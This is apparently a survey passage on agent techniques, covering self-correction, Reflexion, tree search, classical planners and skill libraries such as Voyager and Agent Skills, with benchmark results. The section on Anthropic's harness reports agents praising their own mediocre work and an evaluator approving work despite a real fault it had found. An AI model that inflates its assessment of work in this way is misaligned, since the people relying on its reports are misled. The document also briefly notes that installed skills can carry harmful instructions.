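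None of those four was a reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which came later, checked its own work as it reasoned. It needed an outside signal of correctness during training, but not when answering questions. Other researchers trained models directly to correct themselves. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Aviral Kumar and colleagues on doing this through reinforcement learning.

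This makes it unsafe to apply the 2023 result to current models. However, DeepSeek's scores do not show how much of the improvement came from checking rather than from longer or better reasoning. Huang and colleagues also asked models to review a finished answer, which is different from catching a mistake partway through. Later papers also disagree. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in self-correction.

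### Simple retries on HumanEval

Reflection also costs money because it requires more calls to the model. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes Self-Refine as a way to use more computation when a model answers. A fair test would therefore compare reflection with other ways to use the same amount of computation.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on HumanEval in *AI Agents That Matter*. Their simplest alternative, "retry", called GPT-4 again if its code failed the example tests, up to five attempts in all. "Warming" did the same but gradually raised the temperature, which makes the output more varied. The figures below are averages over five runs, and each cost is the total for all 164 problems.

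| Method, using GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, a debugging agent | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, a tree-search agent | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent for less than half the price. Reflexion did no better than a single attempt and cost twice as much. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Reflexion did clearly worse, scoring 80.2% compared with 86.5% for a single attempt.

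The comparison was somewhat uneven because retry and warming used the example tests supplied with each problem, whereas Reflexion, according to its developers, uses tests that the model writes. Kapoor and colleagues describe Reflexion in one place as relying on the supplied tests, but their appendix lists a setting for generating its own. Some of Reflexion's deficit may therefore come from bad tests rather than from reflection. Bad tests don't explain why the elaborate agents failed to beat warming, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the value of reflection for writing code was still an open question. They note that reflection might help more on harder tasks, such as SWE-bench, than on HumanEval's short functions.

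### What coding agents kept

Coding agents kept the tests and the retries, but the separate written critique is harder to find. According to Rombaut, Aider's harness runs the tests and a linter (a program that checks code for likely errors) after each edit. If either reports a problem, Aider sends the error output back to the model, up to a limit called `max_reflections`. Rombaut doesn't describe a separate call in which the model writes a critique.

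That arrangement resembles the version of Reflexion with tests but no written reflection, which brought no gain in Shinn and colleagues' Rust experiment. Huang and colleagues cite other work in which adding the results of running the code to the prompt significantly improved "self-debugging". A current reasoning model may also diagnose the error without a special prompt, which would make the extra call unnecessary.

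In most of the agents Rombaut studied, the model runs tests with its general command tool rather than a dedicated testing tool, so testing and repair become part of the ordinary agent loop. Agentless instead generates 20 candidate patches separately by default and chooses one by majority vote, so no attempt benefits from an earlier failure.

Rombaut cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that measured the effect of asking an agent to write new tests, which is different from running existing ones. They used a minimal scaffold and changed the prompt to add or remove test-writing. The share of issues solved changed by at most 2.6 percentage points.

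Agents also keep notes between sessions, usually in files. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a setup in which each run starts with an empty context and reads a plan, a progress log and a file of standing rules from disk. Unlike Reflexion's notes, these record finished work and project conventions as well as mistakes, and they can carry over to a different task. Some research agents still follow Reflexion's design closely. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes one with an evaluator, a self-reflection step and a memory of at most three notes.

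### Anthropic's separate evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, in which Prithvi Rajasekaran describes an experimental harness built on the Agent SDK. He had found that agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it, even when it was plainly mediocre. He therefore had one agent, the generator, build the application and another, the evaluator, judge it. The evaluator, also a version of Claude, was too generous at first as well, but he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

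Besides reading the code, the evaluator opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would, so its feedback included evidence from outside the model. The evaluator and the generator agreed in advance on what each stage of the build had to achieve, and one stage had 27 criteria. If the work fell below a set standard, the generator received a list of faults to fix.

Rajasekaran reports the following runs. The costs of the first two come from Nextpoint's *Article Review*, and they fit his statement that the full harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

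| Run | Model | Cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game-making program, single agent | Opus 4.5 | $9 | Looked finished, but the game ignored the player's input |
| Game-making program, full harness | Opus 4.5 | $200 | Playable, with some faults in the physics and level design |
| Music program, simplified harness | Opus 4.6 | $124 | Working but limited, after about 4 hours |

The game comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the full harness also had a planner, which expanded a one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features. Rajasekaran reported one run each of the harness and the single agent, and judged the results himself. He also didn't compare the harness with 20 separate attempts by the single agent, which would have cost about the same. Kapoor and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline.

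The evaluator's logs are more direct evidence. In the music program, the evaluator found two faults that the generator had missed. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button did not record anything.

With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran moved the evaluation from every stage to the end of the build. He found the evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, though it still helped with harder parts. This suggests that better models have reduced the need for a separate check but not removed it. The evaluator also took several rounds of tuning. In early runs it would find a real problem, classify it as unimportant and approve the work.

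### A shared pattern or a line of descent

Rombaut overstates Reflexion's historical role in calling its pattern "foundational" to the loop in which agents generate code, test it and repair it. Shinn and colleagues themselves describe earlier systems that did much of the same work. In 2022, CodeT had models write their own tests and used them to choose among solutions, and CodeRL ran programs and used the feedback to repair them. Programmers had been running tests and fixing the failures for decades. Reflexion added the written explanation that carries over to the next attempt, which is the part hardest to find in Aider's loop.

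The evidence also suggests that Anthropic's evaluator did not come from Reflexion. Rajasekaran credits generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique that trains one neural network to produce images or other data and a second to distinguish that output from real examples. He does not mention Reflexion. However, his harness trains neither agent, and the generator improves its work by reading a written critique, as in Reflexion and Self-Refine. On the scale of influence, the harness resembles those two methods, while generative adversarial networks are an acknowledged source.

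## Tree search and classical planners: why they did not become standard

Unlike Reflexion, which has an agent finish one attempt before starting another, tree search compares alternatives along the way. This should help when an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Game-playing programs have relied on tree search for decades, and researchers adapted it to language models in 2023, but few coding agents use it.

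### Tree of Thoughts

Shunyu Yao, who had developed ReAct, published *Tree of Thoughts* in May 2023 with colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind. It treats a problem as a tree, with the question at the root. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch adds a "thought", which might be an equation, a word or a short plan. A program repeats three operations:

1. Propose: the model writes several possible next thoughts for a partial solution.
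2. Score: the model judges, in separate calls, how promising each result is.
3. Select: the program keeps the best results and continues from them.

A breadth-first search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each level. A depth-first search follows the most promising branch until the model rates it as hopeless, then returns to the previous node and tries another branch.

One of the test tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 and uses each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, part of a search could look like this:

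| Level | Proposed equation | Numbers left | Model's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | Impossible |
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Maybe |
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | Impossible |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Sure |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

The solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In the experiment, the program kept up to five partial solutions per level and had the model score each candidate three times. Because the program carried these alternatives forward, it did not need to go back.

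On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 succeeded 4% of the time with chain-of-thought. It solved 45% with a search that kept one partial solution per level and 74% with one that kept five. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had gone wrong by the end of the first equation.

The search also used far more computation than a single attempt. When GPT-4 instead made 100 separate chain-of-thought attempts at each puzzle, at least one was correct for 49% of the puzzles. The 100 attempts cost $0.47 per puzzle and the search cost $0.74, so both methods cost about a dollar per solved puzzle. Separate attempts would have been even cheaper if the program had checked each equation, which is easy to do, and stopped at the first correct one. The search did solve puzzles that 100 attempts could not, but the rise from 4% to 74% greatly exaggerates how much more it solved for the same money.

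Estimates of the number of model calls differ. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) counts an average of 109.1 calls per puzzle, while *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates about 70 nodes with four calls each, or 280 calls. Part of the difference may come from whether three scores returned by one request count as one call or three.

Tree search helped less on ordinary tasks. Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on 100 GSM8K problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions. On a writing task, GPT-4 gave passages written with tree search 7.56 out of 10, and ordinary drafts that the model had been asked to revise 7.67.

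### Searching over actions

Tree of Thoughts searched only over text. Five months later, *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to agents that act. In this method, LATS, each node is a ReAct history of thoughts, actions and observations. LATS uses Monte Carlo tree search, the family of algorithms behind the Go program AlphaGo. It tries branches repeatedly and uses the results to decide which to explore next.

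At each level, LATS picks the child node s with the highest value of

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the estimated value of node s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, p. The weight w controls how strongly the search favours less-visited branches. For example, if w is 1 and the parent has 8 visits, a child with a value of 0.7 and 6 visits scores about 1.29, while a child with a value of 0.5 and 2 visits scores about 1.52. The search picks the second child, although its estimated value is lower.

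LATS then samples several actions from that node, runs them and scores the results. The score combines the model's own rating with how often it proposed the same action. The search continues to the end of a trajectory, and the final reward r updates every node on the path:

V_new(s) = [V_old(s)(N(s) − 1) + r] / N(s)

If the attempt failed, the model also writes a reflection for later attempts, as in Reflexion. The table shows success rates with GPT-3.5.

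| Method | HotpotQA | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% | 28% |
| ReAct, best of many attempts | 38% | 32% |
| Reflexion | 51% | 35% |
| LATS | 63% | 38% |

On HotpotQA, LATS received feedback on whether each answer was correct, as the agent had in the Reflexion experiments. On WebShop, it also received feedback after each purchase, but it bought the right item for only 19 of 50 requests, three more than ReAct did with the same number of attempts. On HumanEval, Kapoor and colleagues found that LATS did no better than a single GPT-4 attempt and cost about 70 times as much.

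### Handing the plan to a classical planner

A language model can also leave the search to a classical planner, a program that computes a sequence of actions from an exact description of the problem. The standard language for these descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which uses one file for the rules (what each action requires and changes) and another for the starting state and the goal.

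In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes the second file. One problem had five blocks in a pile, a goal arrangement, and a rule against putting two blocks on the same block. When GPT-4 planned the moves itself, it put b3 on b5 and then tried to put b2 there too. In LLM+P, GPT-4 instead translates the description into statements such as `(on b5 b3)`. A planner called Fast Downward then finds the moves, and GPT-4 translates them back into English.

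LLM+P solved 90% of 20 problems about stacking blocks. GPT-4 on its own found a correct plan for 30%, and Tree of Thoughts for 5%, although a 200-second limit may have cut its search short. LLM+P did as well or nearly as well in several other domains but solved none of the problems about painting floor tiles. Without a worked example of how to translate a problem into the planner's language, it solved nothing in any of the seven domains.

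LLM+P is hard to use in a coding agent mainly because a human expert has to write a rules file for each domain. The rules for stacking blocks fit on a page, but nobody can write down in advance how every possible edit to a file such as auth.ts would affect the tests.

### Kambhampati's case for outside verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University also wrote the main criticism of ReAct, proposes a looser combination in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that a language model mostly retrieves plans resembling those in its training data. The model can suggest good candidates but can't guarantee that they work, so another program should check them.

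Their best evidence comes from block-stacking problems in which the names of the objects and actions are disguised. The disguise makes no difference to a classical planner, because the structure of the problems stays the same. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems with the usual names and none with the disguised ones, while GPT-4 fell from 210 to 1. A model that worked out plans from the rules should not have depended so heavily on the names.

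They also reject the idea that a model can check its own work. When GPT-4 reviewed its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, the results got worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. They describe the "tree" in Tree of Thoughts as mainly a way to vary the prompts, and note that ordinary software can easily verify the answer to a Game of 24 puzzle.

In the LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan, verifiers list its faults, and the model tries again. A plan that passes is correct according to the verifiers' rules. Within 15 rounds, this raised performance to 82% on ordinary block problems and 70% on a logistics task. On the disguised block problems it reached only about 10%, because a verifier can't help much if the model never proposes a good plan.

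The claim that language models "can't plan" was too broad for the evidence, which covered models up to GPT-4o but none trained to reason at length. The argument for outside checks has held up better. Kambhampati and colleagues count unit tests as verifiers, and note that researchers in automated programming had already adopted this approach because they had no ready-made solver. Coding agents therefore use a version of their proposal whenever they run tests and repair the failures, but passing the tests guarantees much less than passing a planner's verifier.

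### Two coding agents with tree search

Neither tree-search agent in Rombaut's sample was popular. Moatless Tools had about 600 stars on GitHub and DARS-Agent had 70, compared with 72,000 for Codex CLI and 100,000 for Gemini CLI, both of which run sequential loops.

Moatless Tools offers full Monte Carlo tree search. A value function gives each node a reward between −100 and 100, and the program passes these rewards back up the tree. When the search ends, a separate step compares the finished trajectories and picks one. The ordinary loop and the search use the same agent for each step, so developers can add tree search to an existing agent without rewriting it.

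DARS-Agent, a modified copy of SWE-agent, uses a depth-first search. According to *DARS* (2025), it first completes one ordinary run and saves the important decision points. It then returns to them, samples alternative actions and has the model choose among them. Branching at edits was particularly effective, which makes sense because a different edit changes the outcome more than a different way of opening a file. Unlike Moatless, DARS-Agent keeps no numerical rewards, so a bad final result doesn't affect how it evaluates earlier choices.

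### The cost of a small search

A rough calculation shows how much work even a modest search would add to a coding agent's run. Suppose an ordinary run takes 20 steps, each with one model call and one command. A search keeps the best two partial runs at every step, runs three different actions from each, and has the model score every result.

The first step needs three calls to propose actions and three to score them. Each of the other 19 steps needs six of each. The total is 6 + 19 × 12 = 234 calls, nearly 12 times as many as the ordinary run. If that run costs $1, the search costs about $12, although cached prompts would reduce the difference.

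Each of the 117 actions also needs a copy of the project in the right state. If the program can't copy the project directly, it has to start again and replay the earlier commands, so an action at step 20 requires 20 commands. The whole search then requires 1,257 commands instead of 20, and some of them may run slow test suites.

The user also waits longer. At 10 seconds per call, the model calls in the ordinary run take 3 minutes and 20 seconds, while those in the search take 39 minutes if made one after another. Even if all the calls at each stage run at once, the search takes twice as long as the ordinary run, because the agent has to wait for the scores before each new step.

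For slightly less money, a developer could start 11 separate runs at once, each in its own copy of the project, and test the results. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. Runs of the same model often make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. But separate runs are far easier to build, and they take little longer than a single run.

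### Undoing actions and scoring unfinished work

Another possible reason, besides cost, why coding agents avoid tree search is that the search has to be able to abandon a branch without lasting effects. Zhou, Yan and colleagues say that returning to an earlier state is easy in many language tasks, because the program can paste the earlier text back into the prompt. But restoring the prompt doesn't undo actions such as sending an email or deleting records from a live database. The researchers acknowledge the need to return to earlier states as one of the method's two main limitations, along with its cost.

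Irreversible actions only partly explain why tree search did not become standard in coding agents, because most of these agents' work is editing files, which can usually be undone. Moatless Tools keeps its edits in memory, so it can branch without copying the disk. DARS-Agent resets its container (an isolated environment for running code) and replays every action from the start, which Rombaut calls correct but expensive deep in the tree. Codex CLI can undo actions and roll back a conversation, but it runs a sequential loop.

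Weak scoring is probably the more serious problem. In the crossword task from *Tree of Thoughts*, GPT-4 sometimes abandoned a correct solution because it took a rare word, such as "agend" (an old form of "agendum"), for a mistake. Without this pruning, the search found the right solution to 4 of 20 puzzles, including 3 that the normal search had missed, but the program chose only one of them as its best answer. Scoring also mattered for LATS, whose success rate on HotpotQA fell from 63% to 37% when the researchers removed the model's ratings.

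Unfinished software work is harder to score than an unfinished crossword. *SWE-Search* (2024), a tree search for software agents, uses prompts to assess whether a search of the code was well defined and whether the code it found relates to the problem. But a sensible search can still lead to a bad fix, and a run that looks unpromising may be one edit away from passing the tests.

Search is more worthwhile when a task has many dependent steps and the options at each step can be scored well. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) used a trained value model instead of prompting for scores. Its most sophisticated searches clearly beat simpler ones in chess endgames but were about equal to them on GSM8K and the Game of 24. On GSM8K, tree search also had little advantage over sampling several complete solutions and scoring them.

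An agent run has many steps, like a chess endgame, so this result doesn't rule out search for coding. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, which make a value model much easier to train. No public study compares tree search with separate runs across current commercial agents, and the companies have not explained why they use sequential loops. High cost and unreliable scores seem the most likely reasons.

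### Going back within a chain of thought

A model can also search within its own reasoning. *Algorithm of Thoughts* put examples of complete searches, including the dead ends, into the prompt for the Game of 24. The model then explored and abandoned options in a single call, and solved 71% of the puzzles. Tree of Thoughts solved 69% in the same comparison and generated more than five times as much text.

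Training also had a large effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 3% of the puzzles before fine-tuning. It solved 12% after fine-tuning on 900 examples of ordinary chains of thought, and 63% after fine-tuning on 900 examples of searches. The test used only one type of puzzle, with a simple structure, but the result suggests that a model can learn to do much of what the outside program did in Tree of Thoughts.

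DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no examples of searches, and the model learned to try alternative approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, without success. DeepSeek planned to have a model search for answers, guided by a value model, then train both on the results and repeat.

DeepSeek gives two main reasons for the failure. First, a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a player can move in a chess position. DeepSeek limited how far each node could expand, but this risked trapping the search among mediocre solutions. Second, the value model guided every step, so its mistakes affected everything that followed, and it was hard to train well. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the language model could not keep improving through its own searches without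 a good value model.

Search failed here as a training method, but DeepSeek accepted that search with a trained value model could still improve answers when the model is in use. It published no scores from the failed experiment, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to working. Others have kept trying to train models with search. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses a modified Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning, choosing the next node to expand from all the tree's leaves instead of working down from the root each time.

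Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its report on the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as DeepSeek's. Moonshot trained the model without Monte Carlo tree search, value models or process reward models, and relied on reinforcement learning with long chains of thought. The company argued that a longer chain gives the model more room to plan, notice mistakes and correct them. The two reports show that a laboratory could train a strong reasoning model without explicit tree search, but they do not rule out that search would have helped.

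With this kind of backtracking, a reasoning model can consider three edits to auth.ts and reject two before it touches the file, and it only has to generate some extra text. But it can only predict the test results, whereas a search over real actions would run the tests.

### Where search did ship

The simplest alternative to a tree is to sample several complete answers. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in March 2022, more than a year before Tree of Thoughts. The model writes k separate chains of thought, and the program returns the most common answer:

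ŷ = argmax_y #{i : yᵢ = y}

Here yᵢ is the answer from chain i, and the formula picks the answer y that appears most often. If five chains give 9, 9, 8, 9 and 7, the program returns 9. No model has to score unfinished work, and all the chains can run at once. The method needs answers that can match, so it suits numbers better than essays or code patches. It also fails when the model usually makes the same mistake. In the Game of 24, a majority vote among 100 chains solved 9% of the puzzles, although at least one chain was right for 49% of them.

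Search did reach commercial products in the broader sense of comparing alternatives. Google describes the Deep Think mode of Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, as exploring several ideas in parallel before it answers. That year, OpenAI also added an option to the cloud version of Codex that produces several solutions to one task and lets the user choose. Google has not published enough about Deep Think to show whether it uses a vote, a scoring model or some form of tree, and a closed product could run a tree search on its servers without users being able to tell.

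Open-source coding agents also compare complete attempts. SWE-agent has an optional mode that makes several full runs, sometimes with different models, and then uses a reviewer model to pick the best. Within each run, the agent still uses test results to guide its next steps, so the mode combines sampling with the ordinary loop.

More elaborate search has worked best where a program can score every candidate. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, a language model wrote small programs for mathematical problems and an automatic evaluator tested them. AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, extends this to larger programs. Gemini models propose changes to existing code, evaluators score the results, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which versions to build on. Google reports that a rule AlphaEvolve discovered for scheduling jobs in data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the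 company's worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve avoids most of the difficulties that tree search poses for a coding agent. Every candidate is a complete program, so the evaluators never have to judge unfinished work. They can test many candidates at once without changing anything outside the test environment, and no user is waiting for a reply. A small improvement can also justify thousands of failed attempts if Google uses it in all its data centres, whereas a fix to one failing test rarely can.

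## Skill libraries: from Minecraft agents to commercial products

In May 2023, two years before AlphaEvolve, researchers at NVIDIA and four universities published Voyager, a Minecraft agent that also built on its own earlier programs. When a program worked, Voyager saved it as a skill that it could reuse in later tasks. In October 2025 Anthropic launched Agent Skills, which also store procedures for later use, and many coding harnesses now support the format.

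### How Voyager learned a skill

Minecraft sets players no goal. They gather materials and make tools, and better tools let them reach rarer materials. In *Voyager*, GPT-4 plays by writing short JavaScript programs that control the character. The agent repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on what the character is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks have already succeeded or failed. The researchers call this the automatic curriculum.
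2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, and the agent runs it in the game.
3. A separate call to GPT-4 looks at the character's state and judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 revises the program, using this critique, messages from the game and any errors in the code.
4. If the program worked, the agent adds it to the library. After four failed rounds, it moves on to another task.

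In one of the paper's examples, the first program tried to make a stone shovel without enough wood, and the game reported that it needed two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks for the sticks. GPT-4 then added code that counts the sticks and planks and, if there are too few, chops down an acacia log to make more. Once the character had the shovel, the program could go into the library.

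To store a program, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and a second model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Suppose the curriculum later proposes making a stone pickaxe. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it, and the library returns the five programs whose descriptions best match the suggestion combined with the latest game messages. The shovel program would probably be among them, and GPT-4 could call it or reuse its steps for making sticks. Unlike Reflexion's notes, which recorded lessons in words, a Voyager skill is a program the agent can run.

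The check worked partly because the researchers avoided tasks that were hard to check. GPT-4 could not see the screen, so the curriculum's instructions excluded building and planting. The check was still sometimes wrong, for example when GPT-4 did not recognise spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider.

### What the library added

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. No existing language-model agent worked in Minecraft without changes, so the researchers adapted ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. Because this comparison is between whole agents, it doesn't measure the library's effect, but *Voyager* also reports results for the same agent without its library. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each kind, over three runs.

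| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

Voyager made a wooden tool in Minecraft about 15 times faster than AutoGPT, but it was almost as fast without its skill library. The library mattered more later on, because without it the number of items the agent discovered rose at first and then levelled off. Replacing Voyager's curriculum with random tasks also reduced the number of items discovered by 93%, and removing its self-verification step reduced it by 73%.

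In a second test, the agents started in a new world with an empty inventory and attempted four new tasks, such as making a diamond pickaxe. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking an average of 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and took an average of 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed every time on its own and succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library. The library therefore reduced the number of rounds Voyager needed and gave some help to a different agent, although three attempts per task is a small sample.

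### A folder with a SKILL.md file

A skill in Anthropic's format is a folder. It must contain a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description and continues with written instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses a skill for PDF files as its example. Claude could already understand PDFs but had little ability to fill in forms. With the skill installed, a request to fill in a form works like this:

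1. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt.
2. The model judges that the PDF skill fits the request and opens its SKILL.md with a shell command.
3. SKILL.md refers to a second file, forms.md, for instructions on forms. The model opens that file as well, but has no need to open a third one with general reference material.
4. The model runs a Python script from the folder that lists the fields in the form. Neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the context.

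Anthropic calls this "progressive disclosure". An unused skill takes up only a line or two of the context, no matter how large its folder is.

The same design carries a security risk, because a skill can contain harmful instructions or code. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to read the files first if they are unsure.

### Adoption by other vendors

Any agent that can read files and run commands can use such a folder, so other companies could support the format with little work. Posts collected by Willison (2026) show how quickly it spread:

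- December 2025: Support for skills appeared in OpenAI's Codex CLI and ChatGPT without an announcement.
- 18 December 2025: Anthropic published the format as an open standard. Early adopters included Cursor, GitHub, VS Code and OpenCode, and OpenAI's Codex joined the list two days later.
- February 2026: OpenAI let developers use skills through its API.
- 22 October 2026: Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and Block.

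The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists Agent Skills among four new projects announced that day.

OpenAI clearly took the format from Anthropic. VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard* that OpenAI's skill files had the same naming conventions, metadata and folder layout as Anthropic's. Codex also instructs its model to open SKILL.md first and then load only the files it needs.

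By July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues had found skills in nine of the eleven harnesses they studied, all except Aider and mini-swe-agent. Eight supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's earlier standard for connecting agents to outside tools. OpenCode also looks for skills in the folder where Claude Code keeps them, so a user can switch between the two without moving any files.

These counts show that the harnesses can load skills, but not how often people use them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of about 2 million skills in public collections, which also reflects supply more than use.

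### How the two designs differ

| | Voyager | Agent Skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | GPT-4 | Usually a person or company, sometimes the model |
| Contents | One program | Written instructions, with optional scripts and documents |
| Check before storage | The program must complete its task in the game | The format requires none |
| Retrieval | A search returns the five closest descriptions | The model reads a list of descriptions and chooses |
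| Growth | Automatic, after each success | Someone has to add a skill, except in a few harnesses |

Voyager had to find out how to do things, whereas a company often wants to give an agent a procedure that its staff already know. Barry Zhang and Mahesh Murag, who created Agent Skills at Anthropic, gave the talk *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead* (2025) five weeks after the launch. They said they had seen the most enthusiasm in large enterprises, which use skills to teach agents their own practices and unusual internal software.

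Skills of this kind are harder to test. It is easy to check whether a character in a game has a shovel, but there is no such simple test for a skill that writes financial reports. Anthropic advises skill writers to start by finding tasks on which the agent fails. Zhang and Murag said they still wanted to develop better tools for testing skills.

The retrieval methods also differ in how much context they use. Voyager's search returns five programs whether the library holds ten or ten thousand, but a list in the system prompt grows with every skill, so some harnesses shorten it. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex limits the list to a share of the context, and OpenClaw leaves out skills that need a program the computer doesn't have. Claude Code can leave a skill off the list until the model works on a matching type of file.

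### Agents that write their own skills

Nous Research's Hermes comes closest to Voyager. Barbaste and colleagues describe a background agent that reviews completed tasks, writes new skills from them and corrects old ones, while another component maintains the collection. Hermes also includes 72 ready-made skills, whereas Voyager's library started empty. Hermes scans skills from outside sources for security problems before installing them, but Barbaste and colleagues mention no check that the skills the agent writes work. Such a check matters because Voyager performed much worse without one.

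In Gemini CLI's more cautious version, a subagent looks through past sessions for procedures worth keeping and puts its proposals in an inbox, where the user can accept or reject them. Claude can also write skills, using a skill called skill-creator, but a user normally has to ask it to.

### Measured effects in 2026

The SkillsBench benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, from cybersecurity to office work, and each task comes with skills written by people. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness with and without these skills. On average, the skills raised the share of tasks completed from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

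Three products were also tested with skills that the model wrote for itself. The agent first used skill-creator to write skills for the task, then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Product and model | Without skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
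| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Li and colleagues examined the runs and found three causes. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skills presented errors as fact.

These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, whereas Voyager stored a program only after it had worked, so the result doesn't test Voyager's method. An agent that doesn't know how to do something is unlikely to write good instructions for it. The result is a reason not to ask a model to write skills in advance, but it is weak evidence about a harness like Hermes, which writes them after finishing a task.

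Human-written skills probably help less in everyday use than the average suggests. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark leaves out some cases where a skill is useless. They did take care to exclude skills that gave away the answer to a task.

The gains also varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics, with software engineering at 11.6. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the model's training covered the procedures poorly. Coding agents may therefore gain less from skills than agents in other fields do. The gains depended on the harness, too. Skills raised Opus 4.7's score from 43.0% to 61.2% in Claude Code, but only from 42.1% to 53.1% in OpenHands.

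Other results for self-written skills are mixed but mostly poor:

- *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier edition of SkillsBench in which they lowered results by an average of 1.3 points.
- *FinSkillBench* (2026) tested skills on investment tasks. Leaving aside one model, agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of runs but rarely became more accurate, so failure to find the skills can't be the whole explanation.
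- *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that self-written skills did help on SkillLearnBench, a benchmark built around tasks that depend on skills, though less than human-written ones.

Automatic improvement of skills looks more promising. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and refines it, and reports the following results on 83 SkillsBench tasks:

| Skills | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% |
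| Self-written | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Automatically refined | 60.7% |

Most of the lead over human-written skills comes from five mathematics tasks, on which the refined skills scored 92.0% and the human-written ones 40.0%. Without those tasks, the overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to just over 1. Human-written skills were clearly better in science, finance and cybersecurity.

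### Anthropic's account of the origin

Neither Anthropic's launch post nor the talk by Zhang and Murag mentions Voyager. Zhang wrote in a comment on launch day that skills "came out of a prototype I built" to show that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent (quoted in Willison, 2025). He called skills a natural conclusion once Anthropic's team realised that it needed only a command shell and a file system.

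Zhang and Murag give an example that sounds much more like Voyager. Claude kept writing the same Python script to style slides, so they asked it to save the script in a skill for later use. Voyager saved such code automatically, whereas here people noticed the repetition. Zhang also called skills a step towards "continuous learning", and Anthropic says in the launch post that it hopes agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own, which would be closer to Voyager than the launched product is.

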